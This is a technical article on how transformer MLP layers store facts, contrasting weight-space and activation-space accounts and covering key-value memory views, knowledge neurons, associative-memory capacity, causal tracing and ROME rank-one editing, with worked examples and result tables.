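# Weight-space and activation-space accounts of model behaviour: what transformer MLP layers store

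## Weights, activations and what an MLP layer writes

Weight-space and activation-space accounts are two ways of explaining why a language model produces the text it does. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, using two kinds of numbers. The weights, also called parameters, are learned during training and then stay the same whatever the user types. The activations are the numbers the network computes from each input. Researchers who favour a weight-space account look in the weights for a fact (the Space Needle is in Seattle) or a behaviour (a habit of flattering the user). Those who favour an activation-space account look for them in the activations.

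Most of the argument is about the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which many papers call the feed-forward layer. Researchers focus on it partly because of its size. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 114.71 billion of the larger model's 116.83 billion weights in MLP layers and just under one billion in attention, the other main component. If a model of this kind stores facts in its weights, nearly all the weights available for storing them are in MLP layers.

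### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, which is a list of numbers (2,880 in the gpt-oss models). Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each token position. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

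Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write one step of the sum as

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at one token position after layer $l$, $a^{(l)}$ is what attention adds and $m^{(l)}$ is what the MLP adds. Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. It takes the vectors at the current token and the tokens before it, transforms them, and adds a weighted mixture to the current position. The MLP processes each position separately, using the same weights. It usually runs after attention, so its input includes what attention just added. GPT-J, an older model common in fact-editing experiments, runs the two in parallel.

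After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, each score is a sum too. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this to split a token's score into the contributions of each attention head, each MLP layer and the original token vector. One can then calculate, for example, how much the MLP in layer 20 raised the score of "Seattle". However, transformers rescale the vector before each component uses it, and the scaling factor depends on the whole vector, so the split is exact only if one treats that factor as a constant.

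Some recent models have moved away from the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's own report, describes a residual stream widened into several parallel ones. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a typical component of one of these models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, draws on about two of its four streams, and that the streams exchange information mainly in the first half of the network. Switching off this exchange in layers 22 to 42 raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by only 1.9%, compared with 41% for layers 0 to 21. The upper half of that model is therefore still close to four separate running sums.

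In 2026 Kimi announced K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that uses a design called attention residuals, which departs further from the ordinary design. The ordinary design gives each layer a plain sum of the earlier layers' outputs, all weighted equally. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes the full form of attention residuals, in which each layer receives a learned weighted average of those outputs. Much of the well-known work on where facts are stored used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which have the plain sum, and it is partly an open question whether the findings carry over to these newer designs.

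### The MLP's output as a sum of columns

An MLP layer has two matrices with a nonlinearity between them:

$$m = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}\,x)$$

The vector $x$ is the rescaled residual stream. The input projection $W_{in}$ turns it into a longer list of numbers, often four times as long (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024, *Formulation*). The nonlinearity $\sigma$ then acts on each number separately to give the activation of one hidden neuron. The output projection $W_{out}$ turns these activations back into a vector of the residual stream's length, and the model adds that vector to the stream. Papers also call $W_{out}$ the down-projection, $W_{proj}$ or $W_{down}$.

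A small example of the last step uses a residual stream of two numbers and an MLP with three hidden neurons, without the rescaling. The nonlinearity is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron's row in the input projection determines how active it is, and its column in the output projection is what it writes to the residual stream.

| Neuron | Its row in $W_{in}$ | Its column in $W_{out}$ | Activation for input (1, 2) | Adds | Activation for input (2, 1) | Adds |
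|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | (4, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 2 | (−2, 2) | 1 | (−1, 1) |
| 3 | (1, −1) | (0, 5) | 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | (0, 5) |
| MLP output | | | | (0, 2) | | (3, 6) |

For the input (1, 2), the input projection gives 1, 2 and −1, and ReLU turns the −1 into 0. The output projection adds 1 times its first column, 2 times its second and 0 times its third, which gives (0, 2). The residual stream goes from (1, 2) to (1, 4). For the input (2, 1), all three neurons are active, the output is (3, 6), and the stream goes from (2, 1) to (5, 7). The columns are the same in both cases, and the input determines only how much of each goes into the sum. Ferrando and colleagues also write the general case as a sum over neurons of activation times output vector, but they write vectors as rows, so the columns here are rows in their notation.

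Most current models use a gated version with three matrices. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, give the form found in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models:

$$\mathrm{GLU}(h) = W_d\,(\phi(W_g h) \odot W_u h)$$

$W_d$ is again the output projection. Two matrices, $W_g$ and $W_u$, replace the single input projection. The model applies a nonlinearity $\phi$ to the output of $W_g$ and multiplies the result, entry by entry, with the output of $W_u$. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced several such variants for transformers, and cut the number of hidden neurons to two thirds to keep the parameter count and the amount of computation the same as with two matrices.

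The output is still a weighted sum of columns, but the weights in the sum can now be strongly negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that the same gated neuron may add its column on one input and subtract it on another. They also note that flipping the signs of both a neuron's row in $W_u$ and its column in $W_d$ leaves the model's computation unchanged. A column alone therefore cannot show whether the neuron pushes the stream towards that direction or away from it.

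Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each MLP layer consists of many smaller MLPs, the experts, and only a few run for any token. In gpt-oss-120b, each layer has 128 experts, and a small routing matrix selects four per token and weights their outputs. The layer's output is still a sum of columns, but it includes only columns from the selected experts. The model uses about 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion weights to process a given token.

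### What it means for a layer to commit information

An MLP layer commits information to the residual stream in the sense that later layers receive only the vector it adds, not the hidden activations or any record of which neurons were active. In the example above, the input (−0.1, −0.5) would leave the first two neurons at zero and the third at 0.4, and the layer would again write (0, 2). Different activations can therefore produce the same vector, so the vector alone is not enough to determine which neurons were active. Later layers also receive this vector only as part of a sum with everything else in the stream.

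Such coincidences can arise in many ways in real models. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer with four MLP neurons per stream dimension in each layer, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The neurons' columns therefore cannot all be linearly independent.

What a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons do this by writing the negative of a direction they respond to. Gerstner and Schütze looked for this pattern in the weights of 12 models. They found that neurons tended to write along the direction they respond to in the early and middle layers, and against it in the later layers. This evidence comes from the geometry of the weights, so it shows what the neurons are set up to do but not how often they do it on real text.

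### Why "weights or activations?" is not a plain either-or

The weights and the input tokens together determine every activation. This is true even when a model picks its next token at random, because that token then becomes part of the input. So a behaviour cannot come from the activations instead of the weights. An activation changes only if the input or the weights change, or if someone edits it during the run.

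In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to the program's state in memory. One reason to study the weights is that they are a finite description of everything the model does, whereas there are far too many possible inputs to go through one at a time. But a weight connects one activation to another, and Olah argues that we can understand the weight only if we understand both activations. In the example, we can't interpret the column (−1, 1) until we know what the two directions of the stream represent.

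The coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. One cannot freely rotate an MLP's hidden neurons into one another, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Ferrando and colleagues explain that this makes single neurons more likely to mean something on their own. It is also a reason to analyse the output projection one column at a time, though many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

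The disagreement is therefore about which description is shorter, which stays accurate on new inputs, and which lets an engineer work out what to change.

### Stored, passing through, or open to change

Much of the literature asks where a fact "is" in a model, and that can mean at least three things.

It can mean which weights store the fact when the model is not processing text. In the example, the output projection contains the column (0, 5) whether or not the third neuron is active.

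It can mean where the information passes during a run. For the input (1, 2) the third neuron contributes nothing, so its column leaves no trace in that run's activations. The usual test is activation patching, in which the researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. Meng and colleagues, for instance, add noise to the vectors of the words "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answers "Seattle", then restore activations from the clean run to see which of them bring the answer back.

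It can also mean where a change would alter the model's output. Suppose we want the layer to write (0, 4) for the input (1, 2) instead of (0, 2). We could change the second column to (−1, 2), change the first to (2, 2), or leave the weights alone and add (0, 2) to the residual stream as the model runs. All three work for this input, but their effects differ on the input (2, 1), where they add (0, 1), (0, 4) and (0, 2) respectively. A successful change at one location is therefore weak evidence that the information was stored there.

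Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that tracing shows where representations carry a fact during a run, which is different from finding the best place to intervene. They say researchers should state which of these two questions they are asking before they use an answer to one as support for the other.

Fine-tuning and steering vectors are two common ways to change a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning is further training on new examples, and it replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + \delta W$. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers. It keeps $W$ frozen and learns only $\delta W$, as the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. A 2,880 by 2,880 matrix has about 8.3 million numbers, while the smallest possible adapter for it has 5,760. A steering vector $v$ is added to the activations at run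 time, changing $h$ to $h + v$, to make the model more honest or more formal, for example. The weights don't change, so removing the vector restores the original model.

There are three competing views of how weights and activations account for a model's behaviour. Some researchers hold that MLP weights are memories, in which the pattern of hidden activations serves as a key and the output projection returns the value stored under it. Others hold that a behaviour is a state the model forms while it runs, so they look for it in the activations. A third view, for which Adila and colleagues supply some of the algebra, is that many weight changes and activation changes are the same change described in two ways. The memory view is mainly about storage, the state view about what happens during a run, and the equivalence view about changes, so some of the evidence that people bring against one view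 bears on a different question.

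## The view that MLP layers are memories

On the memory view, a model's MLP weights contain what the model knows, and the model answers questions largely by looking up the answers in them. The case for this view starts from the similarity between the formulas for an MLP layer and a key-value memory, which compares a query with a list of keys and returns a mixture of the values that belong to the best-matching keys. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that each neuron's row in the input projection is a key, its activation measures how well the input matches that key, and its column in the output projection is the value. The one formal difference is that earlier memory networks used a softmax to make the matches sum to one.

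### Keys that match patterns, values that favour tokens

The resemblance does not show what the memories contain, if anything. To find out, Geva and colleagues randomly picked ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, which had 4,096 neurons per layer. For each neuron, they found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 shared.

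The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, with an average of 3.6 per neuron. Between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted at least one pattern. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly superficial. For example, one neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in the word "substitutes". In higher layers, the patterns had more to do with meaning, and one neuron in layer 16 responded to text about television shows.

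The values gave a weaker result. Multiplying a column by the model's final matrix shows which token the column favours most. The researchers compared that token with the word that actually came next in the neuron's strongest example. Up to layer 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the match rate rose to as much as 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a random guess, so more than 96% of the neurons in even the best layer did not match. Some neurons match clearly, such as one in layer 15 whose column favours "each" and whose examples include "But when bees and wasps resemble each".

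A layer's output also rarely comes from a single memory. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the highest-scoring token for the layer's output was not the highest-scoring token for any of its 4,096 columns.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) used a looser test in their paper *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They checked whether the 30 tokens a column promotes most have something in common. One column in GPT-2 promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". In the Wikipedia model, annotators could assign 55.1% of the top tokens to some concept, against 22.7% for random vectors with similar statistics. In the small version of GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. A layer's complete output was harder to interpret than its individual columns,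 which is some support for treating the neuron as the unit.

The same paper gives a simple account of how a column affects the prediction. If $e_w$ is the output vector of token $w$, adding a column $v_i$ with activation $m_i$ multiplies the token's probability, before normalisation, by

$$\exp(m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)$$

The product $e_w \cdot v_i$ depends only on the weights, so the weights determine which tokens a neuron can raise or lower relative to one another. The activation determines by how much and, if it can be negative, in which direction.

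Geva and colleagues made GPT-2 less toxic by choosing ten neurons whose columns promoted words like "safe" and "thank" and holding their activations at 3 on every input. On prompts that tend to draw toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. They found the neurons by reading the weights, but they changed the activations. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares single neurons with the features obtained by training a separate network to split up activations.

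### Knowledge neurons

A column that favours drinks is not yet a fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind particular facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They used BERT, a model that fills in blanks, and prompts like "The capital of Ireland is \_\_". Each neuron got a score:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i) = \bar w_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha$$

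Here $\bar w_i$ is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt and $P$ is the probability of the right answer. In practice, they raised the activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up how strongly the probability responded at each step. They kept the high-scoring neurons for each prompt, then narrowed these to the ones that recurred across most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact, to remove neurons that respond to the wording.

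This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average. One shouldn't read too much into that number, because the researchers adjusted the second filter for each relation until the average fell between two and five. The effects of the neurons are more informative:

| Change | Neurons chosen by attribution | Neurons chosen for being highly active |
|---|---|---|
| Set activations to zero | right answer's probability falls 29.03% | falls 1.47% |
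| Double activations | rises 31.17% | falls 1.27% |

The neurons were also fairly specific. Two facts with different relations shared 0.09 neurons on average, but two with the same relation shared 1.23, so some of the neurons probably have more to do with the relation "capital of" than with Dublin.

Dai and colleagues then edited the weights by subtracting the old answer's vector from the columns of about four neurons and adding eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and never did when they edited random neurons. In another test, they zeroed the columns of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among birthplace facts. Perplexity on birthplaces roughly doubled, and perplexity on other relations rose by 1.1%.

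This is good evidence that a few neurons can strongly affect a model's recall of a fact. It is weaker evidence that those neurons store the fact, because switching them all off still left the right answer with about 70% of its original probability on average. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) more generally challenges treating such neurons as evidence of stored knowledge.

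### One memory per neuron, or one memory per matrix

All of this work treats each neuron as a memory, so a layer with 4,096 neurons has 4,096 of them. In a second version of the memory view, the key is instead the layer's whole pattern of hidden activations, and the value is what the output projection returns for it. If the keys for many facts are the columns of a matrix $K$, and the values are the columns of $V$, the claim is that training has found weights for which

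$$W_{out} K \approx V$$

In the second version of this view, a fact can be spread across all the neurons in a layer, and each neuron can help store many facts. An uninterpretable neuron would therefore count against the first version, in which each neuron is a separate memory, but not against the second. Meng and colleagues rely on the second version when they edit a fact by changing one output projection.

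A matrix used in this way is a linear associative memory. The idea is much older than transformers, and Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, trace it to work by Anderson and Kohonen in 1972. The simplest recipe, known as the Hebbian rule, adds up one rank-one matrix per fact:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top \qquad\text{so that}\qquad W k_j = v_j\,(k_j \cdot k_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i\,(k_i \cdot k_j)$$

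The first term is the value we want. The rest is cross-talk from other facts, and it vanishes if the keys are all perpendicular.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *MLPs are Hebbians* that, given enough varied examples, an MLP is exactly equal to a Hebbian memory of its own inputs and outputs, after a correction for correlations among the hidden activations. The proof works for any output projection, including one filled with random numbers, so being able to describe an MLP this way does not show that training stored facts in that projection.

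*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) points out that when gradient descent trains a linear layer, each example changes the weight matrix by the product of an error signal and the layer's input. The finished matrix is therefore the starting matrix plus a sum over the training data. This is true of any linear layer trained by gradient descent, including those in attention, so it is no reason to single out MLPs as memories.

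### Why a matrix can hold more facts than it has dimensions

A $d \times d$ matrix can hold more than $d$ facts, even though only $d$ vectors can be mutually perpendicular in $d$ dimensions. The right answer only has to score higher than every other answer, so the model doesn't have to reproduce a value exactly.

Take four facts in two dimensions. The keys for France, Japan, Peru and Kenya are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the values for their capitals are Paris (0, 1), Tokyo (−1, 0), Lima (0, −1) and Nairobi (1, 0). The Hebbian sum is

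$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

For France this gives (0, 2), which scores 2 for Paris, 0 for Tokyo and Nairobi, and −2 for Lima. The other three facts also come out right. But if we swap the vectors for Tokyo and Lima, no matrix gets all four right. Peru's key is the negative of France's, so its output must be the negative of France's output, and Tokyo is now the best match for that.

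Stored facts rarely interfere with each other in high dimensions, because random vectors are nearly perpendicular. Two random vectors of length one in 1,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.03, or $1/\sqrt{d}$. When we look up one fact, each of the others changes a wrong answer's score by the product of two such numbers, about $1/d$, with a random sign. These contributions mostly cancel, so $N$ facts leave noise of about $\sqrt{N}/d$, while the right answer scores about 1. The noise stays small until $N$ approaches $d^2$, which is the number of weights in the matrix.

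Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove this, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that an MLP with $m$ hidden neurons can store about $md$ facts, so its capacity also grows in proportion to its weights. Giorlandino and colleagues give the exact limit for a single matrix when $d$ is large:

$$p \log p = \tfrac{1}{2} d^2$$

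where $p$ is the number of facts. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix this comes to about 46,000 facts, though at the sizes they tested the trained matrices held rather more than the formula predicts. The best matrix isn't the Hebbian sum. In the sum, some right answers score low by chance and lose. The best matrix evens out the scores, so that each right answer ends up just above the highest score its competitors reach.

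### A small memory built by hand

With a nonlinearity, one can store any list of facts exactly, including the one that defeated the matrix. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes a naive way to do it, with one neuron per fact:

$$g(x) = V\,\mathrm{ReLU}(K^\top x - b)$$

Each neuron's row is the key of one fact. The threshold $b$ is high enough that only the matching key exceeds it. For the four countries, $b = 0.5$ works. France's key gives matches of 1, 0, −1 and 0. Subtracting 0.5 and applying ReLU leaves 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. If each neuron's column is twice the vector for its capital, the output is exactly the vector for Paris. The capitals can have any vectors.

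Real questions have a subject and a relation, and an MLP can handle both with neurons that respond to the two together. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) build an MLP whose input is the sum of two vectors, such as "Jack" and "was born in". It uses three neurons for each pair of subject and answer. Given any two of the subject, relation and answer, it can recover the third.

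These constructions take the one-memory-per-neuron reading literally, and they use weights very inefficiently. Each neuron has a row of input weights and a column of output weights, so in a model with GPT-2 small's width of 768, the naive construction uses over 1,500 weights per fact.

### How much trained models store

Trained models store facts far more efficiently. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style models of up to half a billion weights on invented biographies, each giving a person's gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Because the details were random, they could calculate how many bits a model must have stored to recall them. The best models stored about 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times, whatever their depth or width, and about 1 bit per weight after seeing it 100 times.

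One person's details, not counting the name, come to 47.6 bits, so storing them at 2 bits per weight takes about 24 weights. That is roughly four weights per fact, hundreds of times fewer than one neuron per fact would need. If MLPs hold most of these facts, they can't use a separate neuron for each.

The number of bits a model can store per weight depends on the set-up. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured about 3.6 bits per weight on random data, whereas *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 with random labels. In both, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about 1 trillion weights, a little over a third of the number in Kimi's K3.

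### A construction that comes close

Can one build an MLP by hand that is as economical as this? There is a limit to aim for. Picking one answer out of $F$ takes $\log_2 F$ bits, so storing $F$ such facts takes a number of weights proportional to at least $F \log F$, if each weight holds a fixed number of bits. Garcia and colleagues reach that rate with a gated MLP:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = B\,(Ax \odot Gx), \qquad B = \sum_i v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top, \qquad \phi(k) = Ak \odot Gk$$

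The two input matrices, $A$ and $G$, are filled with random numbers and contain no facts at all. They turn each key $k$ into a longer pattern $\phi(k)$. The output projection $B$ is then the plain Hebbian sum over those patterns, so every fact is in the output projection. The construction works because the overlap between two patterns is roughly the square of the overlap between the original keys. An overlap of 0.1 becomes about 0.01, which leaves much less cross-talk. For random keys and values, the right answer beats its closest competitor by a margin of at least

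$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{md}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The margin stays positive as long as $md$, which is proportional to the number of weights, grows in step with $F \log F$.

A positive margin is enough for an MLP on its own, but inside a transformer the margin must be well above zero because attention mixes in other tokens, giving the MLP a slightly wrong key. In one-layer transformers containing these MLPs, the facts became usable only once the margin was large enough to compensate for this noise.

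They also trained a one-layer transformer on authors and their books around a frozen MLP that stored the facts, then replaced that MLP with one trained on a list with 10% of the facts changed. The replacement scored 0.999 on a measure that combines whether the edited facts change, whether the other facts stay the same, and whether answers to rephrased questions reflect the edits. The best existing editing method they tried scored 0.550. This shows that all of a model's facts can be stored in one replaceable part, but the researchers had designed this model to store them that way.

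### What a construction leaves open

A construction proves that some setting of the weights stores the facts, but not that training finds that setting. The best version of the construction, which fits its matrices to the data, needs 6 to 10 times as many weights as an MLP trained by gradient descent to hold the same number of facts, so trained MLPs must be using a more efficient method. Garcia and colleagues limit their analysis to constructed MLPs in one-layer transformers.

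Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, describe a construction that stores facts in the subject vectors instead of the MLP. The vector for a person is a sum of the answers, such as birthplace, occupation and native language, and the MLP only selects the part that answers the question. Gradient descent found solutions of this kind in their small models. When they froze a trained MLP and gave the subjects new vectors encoding a new set of facts, the model answered correctly without retraining, so the MLP can't have been storing the old facts.

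It is hard to say how far this carries over to large models, where most names span several tokens and no single token vector could hold a person's details. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest such a vector might instead form in the middle layers. Something would then have to write the details into it, and the earlier MLP layers could do this.

Attention layers may also store facts. Nichani and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can store its facts in the value matrices of attention instead of the MLP. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed every MLP layer, models that saw each fact 1,000 times still stored about 2 bits per weight. With 100 exposures, removing the MLPs cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. So a transformer can store facts without MLPs, but it seems to need them to learn rarer facts efficiently.

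## Locating a fact and rewriting it in one matrix

Constructions and small models show where a transformer could store facts. The best-known evidence that a larger pretrained model stores them in its MLP layers comes from Meng and colleagues, who studied GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights, 48 layers). They first looked for the activations that carry a fact while the model runs. They then changed a single output projection to replace the fact with a false claim, and checked whether the model answered as if the claim were true.

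### Causal tracing

The first step, which they call causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. It compares three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the subject's vectors before the first layer. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute everything after it.

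Write $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,h}$ for the probability of the right answer in the clean, corrupted and restored runs. Then

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

The total effect is what the noise costs, and the indirect effect is how much of that cost one activation wins back.

Meng and colleagues averaged these over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly. The noise cut the probability of the right answer from about 27% to about 8.5%, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Activations mattered in two places, the last token of the prompt in the final layers and the last token of the subject ("Needle") in the middle layers. The first is unsurprising because the model's prediction comes from there. At the second, restoring the residual stream at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the total.

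The residual stream contains the output of every earlier layer, so the next step was to restore only MLP outputs or only attention outputs. Restoring a single layer had almost no effect, so ten neighbouring layers were restored at a time. At the last subject token, the best group of MLP outputs recovered 6.6 points and the best group of attention outputs recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. These results suggest that the effect at the subject comes from a band of MLP layers rather than a single one.

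The researchers also tested whether the MLP layers contribute to the effect of restoring the residual stream. They froze the MLP outputs at the last subject token at their values from the corrupted run, then restored the residual stream at one layer as before. Restoring it in the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while restoring it higher up worked nearly as well as it had without the freeze. Freezing attention produced no such pattern. A clean vector in an early layer therefore helps mainly because the middle MLP layers respond to it, and above those layers the stream already contains what they added.

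Sometimes the decisive token is an earlier part of the subject rather than its last token, such as "Mitsubishi" in Mitsubishi Electric or "Windows" in Windows Media Player. GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX showed the same overall pattern as GPT-2 XL, but attention in the first layers played a larger role.

From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers retrieve stored information about a subject at the subject's last token, that their outputs add up in the residual stream, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well.

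### Writing a new fact into one output projection

All the runs in causal tracing use the same weights, so tracing alone can't show that those weights store the fact. To test this, the researchers built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats one output projection $W$ as a linear associative memory, with $WK \approx V$ for the facts it already holds, and adds one more key-value pair. For example, the new pair could be chosen to make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris.

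The key $k_*$ identifies the subject. ROME runs the model on "Space Needle" after various short random texts, reads the hidden activations of the layer-18 MLP at the last subject token, and averages them. Averaging makes the key depend less on the text before the name.

The value $v_*$ is the vector that the layer should return for this key. To find it, ROME replaces the MLP's output at "Needle" with a trial vector $z$ and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent until the model predicts "Paris". A penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a building.

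The last step changes the weights. ROME looks for the matrix $\hat W$ that satisfies $\hat W k_* = v_*$ exactly while keeping the squared error on the old pairs as small as possible. If training left $W$ at the best fit for the old pairs, then $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$ gives $\hat W KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$. Subtracting one equation from the other removes $V$, which nobody knows, and leaves

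$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}, \qquad C = KK^\top$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the output we want and the output the layer gives now. The change to the matrix is one column times one row, so it has rank one. The old keys enter only through $C$, which the researchers estimated from 100,000 hidden activations on Wikipedia text. An edit takes about two seconds.

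A layer with two hidden neurons is enough to see what $C^{-1}$ does. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let the stored keys be (1, 0) and (1, 1). We want (1, 0) to return (0, 1) instead. Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

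The layer's current output is (1, 0), so the difference is (−1, 1). The denominator is 1, and the edited matrix is

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Key | Original output | After the edit | After an edit without $C^{-1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
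| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |

Both edits give the new value for (1, 0). Without $C^{-1}$, the row vector in the edit is the key itself, which is not perpendicular to (1, 1), so the edit also changes the second memory. With $C^{-1}$, the row vector is (1, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 1), so the second memory stays the same.

This protection is perfect only because there are two keys in two dimensions. In general, the edit changes the output for any other key $k$ by $\Lambda$ times the dot product of $C^{-1}k_*$ and $k$. A real layer receives far more keys than it has neurons, and $C^{-1}k_*$ cannot be perpendicular to all of them. ROME keeps the total change to other keys' outputs small, but the edit will still affect some of them.

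### An activation edit made permanent

Before changing any weights, ROME finds an activation, $v_*$, that produces the new answer. If we inserted $v_*$ at layer 18 on each run, the model would output "Paris" with its original weights. The change to $W$ makes the layer produce $v_*$ by itself whenever the key for the Space Needle occurs.

A successful edit therefore shows that the MLP's output at the subject controls the answer, and that one matrix can hold the new association. It is weaker evidence of where the model kept the old fact, because the formula uses only the layer's current output, and $v_*$ could override information that other layers supply. Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best in the middle layers at the last subject token, as tracing had suggested. However, Hase and colleagues later found that tracing results for a fact do not predict which layer is best for editing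 it.

### How well single edits work

The researchers first tested ROME on zsRE, a question-answering dataset, with 10,000 separate edits. The model gave the requested answer 99.8% of the time, up from 22.2% before editing, and its accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at 24.2%. This is a weak test because ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%. It also checked for side effects on random facts, whereas an edit is most likely to change facts about similar subjects.

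They therefore built a harder dataset, CounterFact, with 21,919 false statements that the model initially finds unlikely. One says that the headquarters of Gazi University is in Glasgow, when it is in Ankara. Each record has two paraphrases, to check that the edit still works when the wording changes. It also has ten prompts about neighbours, in this case other organisations based in Ankara, whose answers should stay the same. An edit passes if the new answer is more probable than the old one, and a neighbour passes if the old answer is still more probable.

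| GPT-2 XL on CounterFact | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

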